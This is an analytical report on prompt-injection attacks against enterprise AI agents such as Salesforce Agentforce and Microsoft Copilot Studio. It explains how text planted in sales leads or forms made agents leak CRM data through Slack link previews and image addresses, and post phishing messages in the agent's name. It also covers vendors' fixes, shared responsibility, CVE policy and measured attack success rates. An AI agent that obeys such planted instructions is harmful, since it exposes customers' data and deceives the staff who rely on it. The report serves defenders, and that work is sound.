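When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack usually fetches the page to show a preview under the message. If an agent posts a link with customer data in the URL, that fetch sends the data to the server the link points to. An attacker who controls the server can receive the data before anyone reads the message, and nobody has to click the link.

Slack's own servers make the request, so the content security policy of a Salesforce page has no effect on it. The request also does not pass through the employee's browser or the company's network, where security staff might have recorded it.

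*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes an earlier attack on Slack's AI search, found by PromptArmor, in which text planted in a public channel could make the assistant display a link containing private data. The attacker received the data only if an employee clicked the link, so a suspicious employee could have prevented the theft. Automatic previews send the data without a click, so the employee doesn't get that chance.

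Slack's preview worked as intended, since the feature exists to fetch linked pages. 三村 presents the preview and the image as the two ways to send data out once the attacker had bypassed Trusted URLs. Fixing the address check should therefore have closed both routes, and the reports mention no separate change to Slack's previews.

Link previews make an approved domain riskier in Slack than in a browser. PromptArmor had advised customers to block images from approved domains that only need to supply links. In a browser, data can then leave through such a domain only if an employee clicks a link. In Slack, the preview may request the linked page without a click, so allowing links from a domain is nearly as risky as allowing images from it.

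### Phishing under the agent's name

The third problem let an outsider send messages to a company's staff. Slack Knowledge, a standard set of Agentforce actions, includes one called "Reply to a Slack Thread". According to Antipov, Agentforce could use it without confirmation, and the message didn't make clear who had initiated it. Text planted in a lead could therefore make the agent post a phishing message in a thread among colleagues.

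Such a message is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Many companies label email from outside, and staff learn to distrust it. A reply from the company's own agent, in a thread where people are already discussing their work, carries no such label. Salesforce's *Agentforce in Slack* presents the agents as participants that work "side by side" with people.

Salesforce also states that every new Salesforce environment now includes Slack, so customers often have both products. This does not show how many customers had given an agent the reply action.

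In Zenity's AgentForger test, the forged agent sent a Teams message under a real employee's name, so a colleague who doubted the message could have phoned that employee. Colleagues who doubted a SalesBleed message had no one to check with. Trusted URLs could not have solved this problem even if it had worked perfectly, because a phishing message can ask people to call a phone number instead of opening a link.

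The missing confirmation seems inconsistent with Salesforce's earlier announcements. In August 2025, the company said its new confirmation requirement applied to all standard Agentforce actions. In April 2026, after PipeLeak, it said confirmation was on by default for email actions. Forty-seven days later, Zenity reported that the Slack action ran without confirmation. Salesforce may have added the action after the 2025 announcement, or may have considered a reply inside the company less risky than an email to an outsider. An internal reply is less likely to leak data, but it can still deliver an attacker's phishing message.

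Risky Slack actions now require the user's confirmation by default, and messages identify who started them. The confirmation should work fairly well against this attack, because an employee who asked for a summary of a lead has a clear reason to refuse a request to post in an unrelated thread.

The attribution is useful mainly after an attack. It identifies the innocent employee whose request set off the agent, not the stranger who wrote the lead, but colleagues can ask that employee what happened, and investigators can trace the request back to the planted record. Customers who have built their own Slack actions should check whether the new default covers them, because Adversa AI found that Salesforce's default for email did not extend to custom actions.

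### How far "zero-click" applies

In the attack Zenity performed, an employee had to ask the agent to process the lead, so Poireault's statement that SalesBleed worked "without any interaction from the victim" is too strong. The attack was still "zero-click" in the usual sense, since the employee did not have to open a link, approve anything or make a mistake.

The attack worked only if an employee had Agentforce read the leads, so a company that collected leads through a public form but never did this was not at risk. Zenity's emails to its Copilot Studio agent and Capsule's ShareLeak required less of employees, because the arrival of the attacker's text started the agent. AgentForger required more, because the employee had to click the attacker's link.

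An ordinary request could trigger the attack. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that at Black Hat in 2025, Zenity's Michael Bargury planted support cases in a Salesforce system and waited for a salesperson to ask Einstein, Salesforce's AI, a question such as "What are my latest cases?" The salesperson did not have to mention the planted cases. Security training offers little protection here, because employees can avoid the danger only by not using the agent for the work it was bought to do.

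An attacker might not always need the employee, because some companies have an agent start automatically when a lead arrives. The image route would still require someone to display the answer in a browser. But if such an agent posted its summary in Slack, the preview could send the data out with nobody present. I infer this from how the parts work; Zenity's reported tests began with an employee's request.

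### When Salesforce fixed each problem

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Zenity Labs reports the problems to Salesforce |
| August 18 | Salesforce fixes the Trusted URLs bypass |
| August 19 | Zenity Labs confirms that fix |
| August 20 | Zenity Labs confirms that Slack messages identify who started them |
| September 21 | Zenity Labs confirms the fix for the whole chain, including confirmation before posting |
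| September 24 | Zenity Labs publishes SalesBleed |

Poireault reports that Salesforce completed the first fix on August 18, while 三村 and Antipov give August 19 as the day of confirmation. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zenity tested the fix the day after Salesforce released it.

A larger discrepancy is over when Salesforce finished the fixes. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, writes that Salesforce had patched all three problems by mid-August. That date is consistent with the address check, which covers the two routes for stolen data, but not with the approval step for the Slack posting action, which Zenity did not confirm until September 21. Salesforce may have added the step somewhat earlier, so September 21 is the latest date it could have taken effect. A company reviewing its Slack history for suspicious agent messages should search up to that date.

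Salesforce took 78 days to fix the bypass. The year before, it had enforced Trusted URLs 42 days after Noma's report. Customers could do little about the faulty check in the meantime, because it was part of Salesforce's software. Like ForcedLeak, SalesBleed has no CVE, and 三村 found no record of exploitation in public documents.

### What had changed since 2025

The image route in SalesBleed followed the same steps as ForcedLeak. The main difference is that Zenity needed an address that Salesforce's check misread, whereas Noma had to own a domain that Salesforce trusted.

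Salesforce had therefore removed the condition that made ForcedLeak's last step possible, at least for addresses that its check recognised. This made an attack harder, since finding a mistake in a filter takes more skill than buying a domain.

The earlier steps of the attack still worked. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Noma attributed ForcedLeak to weak context validation and "overly permissive AI model behavior" as well as the policy bypass. A year later, an agent would still read a stranger's form entry as possible instructions, and it could still search records that the stranger had no right to see. Protecting those records depended heavily on one piece of software interpreting every address correctly.

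Microsoft's products also remained open to related attacks. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported that Cato Networks had found three new zero-click chains for taking data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Zenity warned that other agents are exposed if they read records from outsiders, can reach sensitive data and display links or images. These conditions are close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but Zenity's last condition is narrower than his, because an agent that displays only plain text can still send data out by email. A company that checked its agents against Zenity's list would catch the routes used in SalesBleed but could miss the one used in PipeLeak.

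## Default settings, customer responsibility and the kinds of fix

Only Salesforce could repair the address check that failed in SalesBleed, because the check was part of its own software. Any customer, however, could have blocked PipeLeak by turning on an existing setting that makes an agent ask before sending email. Vendors seem to have used this difference to decide which findings to fix as defects and which to leave to their customers.

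### The findings compared

The table lists the default that mattered most in each case. "Flaw" in the fourth column means the vendor treated the reported issue as a defect in its product, whatever term the vendor used.

| Finding | Default that mattered | Who could change it | Vendor's label | CVE | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's emails to a Copilot Studio agent (July 2025) | Tools ran without approval, on the maker's credentials | The maker, in part | Flaw, rated critical | None reported | Filter |
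| ForcedLeak, Agentforce (September 2025) | An image allowlist with a lapsed domain | Salesforce only | Flaw | None | Destination control |
| Ticket attack, ServiceNow (November 2025) | Automatic grouping of agents that can find each other | The customer's administrator | Intended | None | Documentation |
| Travel agent, Copilot Studio (December 2025) | General-purpose actions that reach every field | The builder | None reported | None reported | None reported |
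| BodySnatcher, ServiceNow (January 2026) | One shared secret, and account linking by email address alone | ServiceNow, though customers could require MFA | Flaw | CVE-2025-12420 | Permission change |
| Sandbox lookups, Amazon AgentCore (March 2026) | A sandbox that could look up any domain | AWS, though customers could choose another mode | Expected behaviour | None | Documentation, then destination control |
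| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio (April 2026) | Form text joined to the agent's system instructions | Microsoft only | Flaw | CVE-2026-21520 | Not disclosed |
| PipeLeak, Agentforce (April 2026) | An email tool that needed no approval | The customer's administrator | Configuration-specific | None at publication | Default confirmation |
| Rogue Agent, Dialogflow CX (July 2026) | One code environment for all agents in a project | Google only | Flaw | None | Permission change |
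| AgentForger, ChatGPT (July 2026) | Links that could submit instructions to the agent builder | OpenAI only | Flaw | None reported | Permission change |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce (September 2026) | A check that misread some addresses, and Slack replies without approval | Salesforce only, for the check | Flaw | None | Destination control and default confirmation |

ServiceNow, AWS and Salesforce each declined at first to call a finding a defect, and in all three cases customers could have protected themselves by changing a setting. When only the vendor could act, it treated the problem as a flaw and fixed it. Microsoft is a partial exception, because it rated Zenity's attack critical and fixed the problem even though the agent's maker could have prevented the theft by allowing the agent to email only a preset recipient.

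AWS and Salesforce had correctly said that customers could protect themselves by using a safer setting, but both companies later changed the defaults. Evidently, even the vendors did not consider the availability of a safer setting enough to justify the original default.

### What each kind of fix removes

Stealing data with planted text requires all three of Willison's conditions: untrusted content, private data and a way to send the data out.

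A filter addresses the first condition and is meant to keep malicious text from the model. The agent still reads what strangers write, so the filter reduces the danger without removing the condition. After ForcedLeak, Dataconomy quoted Noma's Alon Tron as saying that Salesforce was working to fix the root cause with more robust prompt filtering. Tron also said that it was hard to define what is malicious in a prompt and get an AI to understand it. If David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that the root cause is the model's inability to separate instructions from data, a better filter would not fix it.

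Destination control removes the third condition only for the routes it covers. Trusted URLs covers links and images in an agent's answers, and PipeLeak got around it by using email. 三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defense, which does not prevent the injection itself.

When tools require confirmation by default, a person decides whether a tool call can send data out, so in those cases the third condition depends on that decision. Confirmation also covers changes to records, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

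A permission change either addresses the second condition by reducing what the agent can read or removes the agent's ability to alter records. ServiceNow's role masking is an example. The permission changes in the table also include repairs to isolation and authentication, such as Google's separation of Code Blocks. Those repairs restored limits that should have existed anyway, and they do little against planted text.

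Documentation can lead a customer to remove one of the conditions if the right person reads it and has time to act, but it removes none by itself.

No vendor removed the first condition, because an agent that handles leads or tickets has to read them. The rule of thumb from Willison and Bista would also require an agent's permissions to depend on who wrote the text it reads, and none of these fixes does that. Role masking comes closest, but the agent gets the same roles whether a director or a temp wrote the ticket.

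### The shared-responsibility model

A company that runs software on its own servers is responsible for all of that software's security. If it rents the software as a cloud service, the vendor becomes responsible for securing the buildings, machines and program code, while the company still decides who gets an account and what each person may see. Cloud vendors call this split the shared-responsibility model. According to Salesforce's *Security as a Shared Responsibility Between Provider and Customer*, AWS, Microsoft and Google follow it too, each with a slightly different view of who is responsible for what.

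Salesforce divides its protections into three layers. It builds in and runs the first for all customers. Customers configure the second, which includes sign-in rules and permissions. The third consists of add-on products.

Agent security is split between Salesforce, its customers and add-on products. Salesforce enforces the removal of unapproved addresses, and customers maintain the list of approved ones. According to Salesforce, Security Center, an add-on, provides a central view of prompt injection signals. Salesforce also offers a free Health Check dashboard, but says it covers session, password and identity settings and does not mention agents. A small company that relies on the free tool might get a good score without learning anything about an agent that can email its customer list.

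Dividing responsibility between vendor and customer works well for settings such as a password policy, because their duties barely overlap. If a customer allows weak passwords and someone guesses one, the vendor's login page has still worked correctly. The division is less clear with agents, because the vendor is responsible for the language model's tendency to follow planted text, while the customer is responsible for most of the data and tools the agent can reach. PipeLeak depended on both, so each side could truthfully say that the other's part had contributed.

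This division of responsibility also assumes that customers know how well the vendor's part works. Customers can rely on a login page to reject a wrong password, but no vendor promises that its agents will ignore a stranger's instructions or publishes how often they obey them. Customers therefore have to choose permissions and approvals without knowing how often to expect failures.

### What the vendors' documents ask of customers

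One Salesforce guide gives administrators three duties for agents: governing the data that agents use, designing agents to reach only what they need, and setting up authentication for sensitive actions. It also tells them to validate all user inputs. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* lists input sanitisation, encryption and session timeouts as standard protocols. Neither guide explains how to sanitise a paragraph of ordinary English, which was the hard part in every attack through a lead form. The second guide's guardrails, which it calls a "critical line of defense", include written instructions to the agent. Salesforce warns elsewhere that the effect of such instructions is not deterministic.

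The advice on permissions also has a gap. Salesforce's *Why Secure AI Starts With You* tells administrators that every agent runs as a user who "needs to be tightly scoped". This works for a service agent, the kind that talks to a company's customers, because it acts under its own identity. But an employee-facing agent runs custom actions under the identity of the employee who made the request, according to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*. If a sales director uses such an agent, a company relying on permissions alone could limit what an attacker steals through a planted lead only by restricting what the director can see in the CRM. Removing actions from the agent would be a better fix.

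*Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* is much more exact about service agents and gives an example of enforcing an identity check in software. A shopper who asks about an order must first prove who they are, for instance with a one-time password sent by email. The platform then stores the verified customer's ID in a variable that the shopper cannot set. The order lookup uses that ID to find the customer's orders, then searches only those for the order number the shopper typed. It therefore returns nothing for a stranger's order number, even if the shopper manipulates the model. Tenable's travel agent lacked this check and returned any reservation when given its number.

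The same document requires confirmation for every custom action that changes data or sends email on a user's behalf. However, Salesforce wrote these requirements for companies that distribute add-ons in packages, so an administrator who builds an action for colleagues can ignore them. PipeLeak reportedly used an email tool on a custom subagent.

Microsoft's *Security and governance* explains that administrators set the data policies controlling which connectors a Copilot Studio agent may use. Adversa AI found that, by default, these policies were not enforced and runtime monitoring by an outside provider was off. Microsoft addresses its agent security playbook to administrators and architects, but many people who build agents are neither. Someone may build an agent that connects a public form to an email action without ever seeing the playbook, and without an administrator who has read it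 knowing that the agent exists.

ServiceNow leaves customers to choose each agent's roles, each tool's execution mode, and which agents share a team. Customers also have to check whether the prompt injection filter blocks attacks or only logs them.

Data masking normally hides personal details from the language model, but Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* lists it as disabled for Agentforce. Customers cannot turn this protection on themselves, though they might expect to have it.

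### The case for customer responsibility

Only the customer knows what an agent is for. Giving an agent a public form, a customer table and an email tool may be a serious mistake at one company and the agent's purpose at another. If Microsoft had blocked agents from emailing outside addresses, it would have stopped both the theft Zenity demonstrated and ShareLeak, but it would also have stopped every agent that answers customers' questions by email.

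In several of the cases, customers already had access to settings that would have limited the damage, such as fixed email recipients in Copilot Studio, separate agent teams in ServiceNow and a DNS firewall at AWS. To use them, customers only had to decide where data should be able to go and did not need to understand how a language model works.

Customers also have to notice when an old decision no longer makes sense. *AI is changing what Salesforce security needs to govern* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method from the security company WithSecure in which a company maps what each workflow relies on before asking whether the workflow is secure. One of WithSecure's examples is a discontinued Salesforce integration whose credentials still work. Salesforce can hardly tell whether an inactive integration is obsolete or runs once a year for an audit.

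### The case for vendor responsibility

Most customers probably keep the defaults. The best evidence comes from Copilot Studio in 2024, when new bots needed no sign-in by default and Zenity found tens of thousands of open ones. Some companies wanted public bots, but it is hard to believe that so many builders deliberately chose no sign-in. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's platform often grouped agents into a team without users realising it, and a customer cannot accept a risk that nobody at the company knows about.

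Vendors also invite people without security training to build agents. Microsoft promotes Copilot Studio as a way to streamline workflows "without being a pro developer", and Tenable treats the no-code interface as part of the attack surface for that reason. A vendor that lets people build agents without expertise can't reasonably assume they know how to secure them.

The strongest argument is that customers can't fix the fault that makes the other precautions necessary. They can't change how the model reads its context or, in most cases, how the platform assembles it. For example, when Microsoft's software joined a form entry to an agent's system instructions, no setting would have kept them separate.

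Customers' knowledge of their own business is not a strong argument against safer defaults, because a company that wants its agent to email strangers can still turn approval off. Only the company can make that decision, and a safer default means it has to do so consciously. With a permissive default, it need not think about the matter at all. The drawback of safer defaults is some annoyance for customers whose agents were harmless.

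Vendors could also use their records of each agent's connections to warn customers about risky combinations. A new Copilot Studio agent has no public form or email tool until someone connects them, so Adversa AI is imprecise when it writes that the platform meets all three of Willison's conditions in its documented default configuration. Because the platform stores these connections, it could warn a maker who adds an email tool to an agent that reads a public form and can see customer records. That would be more specific than Microsoft's existing warning about event triggers.

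On balance, the vendor should be responsible for the default settings and for whether its controls work as described, and the customer for loosening either. By that standard, Salesforce was mainly responsible for PipeLeak while approval was optional. The customer would be mainly responsible if an administrator had turned off an approval requirement that was on by default. Responsibility is hardest to assign for Tenable's travel agent, because the builder connected an action that could rewrite prices, but its name gave little indication of this.

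### Guidance from OWASP and the UK's cyber agency

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit community whose top-ten lists many security teams use as a baseline. The first entry in its OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) is "agent goal hijack", in which injected instructions or poisoned content redirect an AI agent. Claw Times places ShareLeak in this category. Other entries cover the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of inherited credentials, so a single attack such as PipeLeak can fall under three entries.

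Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches the OWASP list to the company's products. Microsoft had some influence on the list, since its AI red team reviewed it before publication and two employees sat on an expert review board. Microsoft observes that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. This is a fair description of the ServiceNow ticket attack, and it is why calling an agent's behavior "intended" is a weak answer to a security report.

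Microsoft's answer to goal hijack relies partly on detection. Its article describes how staff could use Agent 365, a management product, to detect an agent opening a sensitive document, investigate, and restrict the agent "before any impact occurs". In Zenity's attack, the stolen file arrived within seconds of the email, too quickly for anyone to investigate, so detection by people would mostly limit a second theft. The article also describes stronger protections. For example, a Copilot Studio agent cannot add tools to itself, because any change to its logic requires someone to republish it. But neither Zenity nor Capsule needed a new tool, since the builder had already supplied the email action.

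David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, advises using ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and lowering its privileges when it reads an outsider's text. This agrees with OWASP's list that an agent's permissions matter as much as the text that reaches it. Neither source specifies which of these limits a company's vendor should have supplied.

### What human confirmation can and cannot stop

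Salesforce, ServiceNow and AppOmni all recommend human confirmation for risky tools. This has an advantage over a filter because the person judges the action rather than the wording that led to it.

Confirmation would probably have stopped PipeLeak, the phishing messages in SalesBleed, and the copying of the ServiceNow ticket. It would not have stopped ForcedLeak, and the attackers in BodySnatcher and AgentForger got around it. Confirmation works only if the platform identifies who is approving and prevents agents and agent builders from changing the requirement to confirm.

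The main objection to approval requests is that people stop reading them if they always approve them. Suppose a sales team's agent asks for approval 100 times each working day, or 25,000 times a year, and one of those requests is malicious. The employee who sees it has approved thousands of harmless requests that looked much the same. At ten seconds each, the team also spends about 69 hours a year on approvals. If the agent asks only before emailing an address outside the company for the first time, and this happens four times a day, the team spends less than three hours a year on 1,000 requests, and an unusual request is much easier to notice.

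An attacker can also exploit a person's trust in the agent to obtain unsafe approvals, which OWASP includes in its ninth risk, "human–agent trust exploitation". Planted text could make the agent explain that the prospect has asked for a list of reference customers, which sounds like a reason to approve. A confirmation box is safer if ordinary software fills it in from the tool call, showing the actual recipient and the full message, than if the model describes what it is about to do.

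None of the disclosures measured how often employees approve a malicious request, so the size of this problem on agent platforms is unknown. The researchers who stress it often sell automated alternatives, as Capsule does. But vendors that offer confirmation as the remedy haven't published figures either, though they have the usage data to do so.

Approving an agent's action takes an employee a few seconds if they are already chatting with it. An unattended agent has to wait for someone, who must first work out what it was doing, so fixed recipients or standard replies usually suit it better. If the agent must write freely to strangers, it could save its emails as drafts for staff to send. Staff would still save time on writing, but replies would no longer be instant.

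The settings described so far apply to a tool in every run. A more selective rule would require approval only after the agent has read an outsider's text, and would let it email the same people without approval when it has read only internal records. This would reduce the number of approval requests, but the platform would have to track the source of each piece of text, including text that someone has copied from a lead into an internal note.

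### When a cloud flaw gets a CVE

The CVE system developed around software that customers install. Cloud vendors update their software themselves, and for years most saw no reason to announce the updates.

According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022), a former CVE rule from 2019 allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if the flaw "requires customer or peer action to resolve". Microsoft issued CVEs for its cloud flaws only when it wanted customers or the industry to act.

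Tenable criticised this practice in 2022 after reporting flaws in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its chief executive, Amit Yoran, complained that Microsoft took 89 days to privately acknowledge how serious the problem was, did so only when Tenable was about to go public, and still had not told customers. Microsoft replied that customers did not need to do anything, according to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*. Tenable also said that Microsoft had reclassified the report from a security issue to a "best practice recommendation" in the final days, TechTarget reports. ServiceNow's "intended" and Salesforce's "configuration-specific" have the same effect, because recommendations and intended behaviours do not get a number.

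In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install (Microsoft, 2024). Google Cloud later adopted a similar policy for critical flaws, SecurityWeek reports. The CVE program's newer rules also call for a CVE number when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if customers don't need to do anything. Under its 2024 policy, Microsoft has disclosed critical Azure flaws that its own staff found, that no one is known to have exploited, and that customers would otherwise never have heard of, as in The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities*.

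Copilot Studio had received CVEs for conventional flaws before ShareLeak. Adversa AI lists three from 2024, all of which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. So ShareLeak's CVE was unusual because the flaw was a prompt injection, not because it was fixed in the cloud. The public record of the CVE, CVE-2026-21520, has the tag "Exclusively Hosted Service", which marks a flaw in software that only the vendor runs.

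Prompt injection fits the CVE system awkwardly, because a CVE normally describes a fault that a vendor can fix, after which the product is no longer affected. Zenity's Michael Bargury says that hijacking an agent "is not a vulnerability you can fix" because it is inherent in such systems, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. If he is right, a CVE can only cover one route for getting planted text in or data out, and the agent remains open to other planted text after the vendor closes that route. Assigning CVEs is still useful, as it is for web browsers, which also continue to have flaws after each fix.

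CVEs are still assigned unevenly, even for nearly identical attacks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) describes a flaw in a connector between AI agents and Slack that Anthropic had already retired. Like SalesBleed, the flaw let planted text leak data through Slack's link previews. It has a CVE with a severity score of 9.3, but SalesBleed has none. One possible reason is that people could still be running the connector themselves and needed to know about the flaw, while Salesforce could change Agentforce for everyone.

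Microsoft's record is also mixed. It rated both Zenity's email attack and ShareLeak critical, but only ShareLeak has a reported CVE, even though Zenity's report came eight months after the 2024 announcement. Google issued no CVE number for the Dialogflow flaw that let someone who could edit one agent control others, which may mean Google did not consider it critical.

### What customers lose without a number

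Many companies feed CVE records into software that opens a task for each new flaw in a product they use. A finding without a CVE number opens no task, so the company depends on an employee happening to read about it in the news. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which US government agencies must act on, also includes only flaws that have a CVE. ForcedLeak had none, so the list could not have included it even if criminals had exploited the flaw. Vendors that disclose more flaws also look worse to buyers who compare vendors by their published flaws.

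Security Point Break (2026) points out that cloud fixes have an advantage, because the vendor often repairs a critical flaw before customers know about it. But customers then have to trust the repair, and they still need to find out whether their own data was exposed and whether anyone used the flaw before it was fixed.

A CVE alone doesn't answer those questions either, as ShareLeak's vague record showed. A useful notice about an agent platform has to identify the feature involved, the dates when it was vulnerable, and the traces an attack would leave in the customer's logs.

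## Who finds these flaws and what their evidence can show

Customers often learn how an attack on their agent platform works from the company that discovered it, and that company usually sells a security product. Seven security firms produced all eleven main findings, from Zenity's emails in 2025 to SalesBleed in September 2026.

| Finder | Findings | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | Copilot Studio emails, AgentForger, SalesBleed | Monitoring and control of AI agents |
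| AppOmni | ServiceNow ticket attack, BodySnatcher | Security for cloud business software |
| Capsule | ShareLeak, PipeLeak | Software that blocks agents' harmful actions |
| Noma | ForcedLeak | A security platform for AI agents |
| Tenable | Copilot Studio travel agent | Tools that find weaknesses in a company's systems |
| BeyondTrust | AgentCore lookups | Control of privileged accounts |
| Varonis | Rogue Agent | Data security |

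### Disclosures and product launches

AppOmni tied its research to a sale most directly. *AppOmni launches AgentGuard to secure ServiceNow AI agents* (MacAndrew, 2025), published on November 19, 2025, covered both the ticket attack and the new product. AgentGuard lists a company's agents, checks their settings and blocks prompt injection, so it addresses nearly every weakness that AppOmni had just described. In the same article, Aaron Costello said companies that were not closely examining their settings were "likely already at risk". His test does not support the word "likely", because the attack needed record tools that ran without approval and AppOmni did not report how many customers allowed that.

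Capsule announced the two flaws it had found, its product and a $7 million seed round together on April 15, 2026. Microsoft had patched ShareLeak three months earlier, so Capsule could have described that attack in January. It may have been waiting for Salesforce to deal with PipeLeak, but the date also suited Capsule, which was introducing itself to customers.

Noma published ForcedLeak in September 2025, shortly after raising $100 million for its agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek. The post came too late to attract that investment, but an attack on a product as well known as Salesforce's is good advertising to the companies Noma wants as customers.

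### Why security firms find so many of them

Researchers can't lawfully plant instructions in another company's CRM without permission, so to test an agent platform they need their own instance, with the AI features switched on, made-up records to steal, and an agent built the way a customer would build it. A firm whose product connects to Salesforce or ServiceNow probably keeps such an instance anyway.

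It also employs people who know the platform well, such as Zenity's Michael Bargury, a former security architect at Microsoft. Costello found the route to BodySnatcher in ServiceNow's own code, where few outsiders would have known to look.

Bug bounties, the rewards vendors pay for reported flaws, would hardly fund this work on their own. Microsoft's $8,000 award to Zenity would pay a researcher with a $200,000 salary for about two weeks. A security firm has to get most of its return from publicity and sales.

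There are exceptions, such as Johann Rehberger's early work on image addresses and the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala's test of Amazon's network advice. Vendors also look for flaws. Google employs red teams to attack its own products, including Gemini, and runs a reward programme for outside researchers. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

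Vendors' own staff may well find more of these flaws than the public record suggests, because a vendor can fix a weakness in its own cloud service without telling anyone. Security firms gain little from a discovery they keep quiet, which partly explains why so many of the finders on record are startups.

### What one successful attack establishes

A proof of concept shows that an attack worked at least once, on a particular set-up, with the model the platform was using at the time. For most of these findings, the vendor confirmed that much. AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's lookups, and OpenAI accepted the AgentForger report. ServiceNow disputed that the ticket attack was a flaw but agreed that its agents behaved as Costello had described. Vendors have good reason to contest a false report, so their agreement is better evidence than a second security firm's would be.

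The vendors' agreement covers the mechanism, but not everything the finder says about the possible damage. Salesforce patched ForcedLeak, but that does not confirm Noma's statement that attackers could have altered CRM records. There is no reported confirmation from Microsoft of Tenable's travel agent result, but this result needs confirmation less than the others do because anyone with Copilot Studio can connect the same SharePoint actions and see what they return.

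Outsiders usually can't repeat an attack on these platforms after the vendor has fixed it. A sceptic can test an attack on an old copy of installed software, but Agentforce and Copilot Studio run on their vendors' servers, where the fix replaces the vulnerable version. Readers of the ForcedLeak post therefore have to rely on Noma's screenshots and Salesforce's brief statement.

Severity scores deserve less weight than the confirmations. Noma, which found ForcedLeak, calculated its 9.4 score. ServiceNow scored BodySnatcher at 9.3, while Microsoft and AWS each gave 7.5 to the flaws in their products. Noma's score is the highest, but only slightly above ServiceNow's, and four scores are too few to show that finders inflate them.

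The largest gap is that Noma, AppOmni, Tenable and BeyondTrust did not report how often their planted text or prompts worked. Models vary from run to run, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will work. If an attack works in a single run, the true success rate could still be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If researchers run it 19 more times, which might take an afternoon, and it works every time, the rate is very probably above 86%.

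Even the 5% figure is reliable only if the researchers didn't choose the wording because it worked. Noma optimised the employee's request, which a real attacker could not have written. A company would need to know how often other wordings worked to judge whether one malicious lead among thousands is a remote danger or a near certainty.

### How many customers were exposed

A test instance can't show how many real companies have the same set-up. The ticket attack on ServiceNow worked only where a company had deployed suitable agents, put them in the same team and let the record tools run without approval. MacAndrew's figure of 8,400 businesses using ServiceNow is therefore not a count of those at risk from the attack.

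Suppose a fifth of the 8,400 companies had deployed such agents, half of those had them in one team, and a quarter of those had dropped the approval step. The attack would then have been possible at 210 companies. If the percentages were 60%, 90% and 75% instead, it would have been possible at about 3,400. These percentages are invented, and nothing AppOmni published indicates which set is closer to the truth. ServiceNow could estimate the number much more accurately for the instances it hosts, because its platform stores the settings.

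Zenity could count open Copilot Studio bots in 2024 because they are visible from outside. The same method would not show how many companies were vulnerable to ShareLeak or PipeLeak, because outsiders cannot see an agent's permissions and approval settings.

The published cases are also a poor guide to which platform is safest. Security firms write about attacks that worked, since a post about an agent that resisted them would attract few readers. They also concentrate on platforms that their customers use. Salesforce and Microsoft may appear so often because their agents are weak, popular, or most familiar to these firms.

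### Experiments that count the failures

Academic experiments do report success rates, but usually for simulated agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues, 2024) simulates workplaces in which an agent handles email, Slack messages, bank transfers and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. In each security test, a user asks for something harmless, and the agent encounters text planted by an attacker while doing it. A program then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether money moved to the wrong account, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's answer.

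The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than a quarter of cases. Adding a detector for malicious text lowered the rate to 8%, which is still high for an agent that reads a public form.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, using both direct and indirect prompt injection. About 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. But when the researchers turned the strongest attacks into a standard test, nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

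A company that sees its agent ignore one planted instruction therefore still knows little about whether the agent would ignore the hundredth. However, the competition's attackers had advantages over someone who plants instructions in a lead form. They could see how an agent responded and try again, while the lead-form attacker usually sees nothing unless the theft works.

Neither experiment tested Agentforce, Now Assist or Copilot Studio, with their filters, address checks and approval steps. The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The results make it plausible that the security firms' demonstrations didn't succeed by luck alone, but they don't show how often any one of those attacks would work.

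### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

By 2026 researchers were finding planted instructions on ordinary websites. In April, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results. Many of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an attack to explain it.

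Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or efforts to guide or deter AI readers. Google found a small number of crude attempts to steal data. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

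Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on March 3, 2026, is more alarming in tone. Unit 42 writes that prompt injection is "being actively weaponized" and lists 22 methods attackers used to construct or hide their instructions. The paper's main example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in use.

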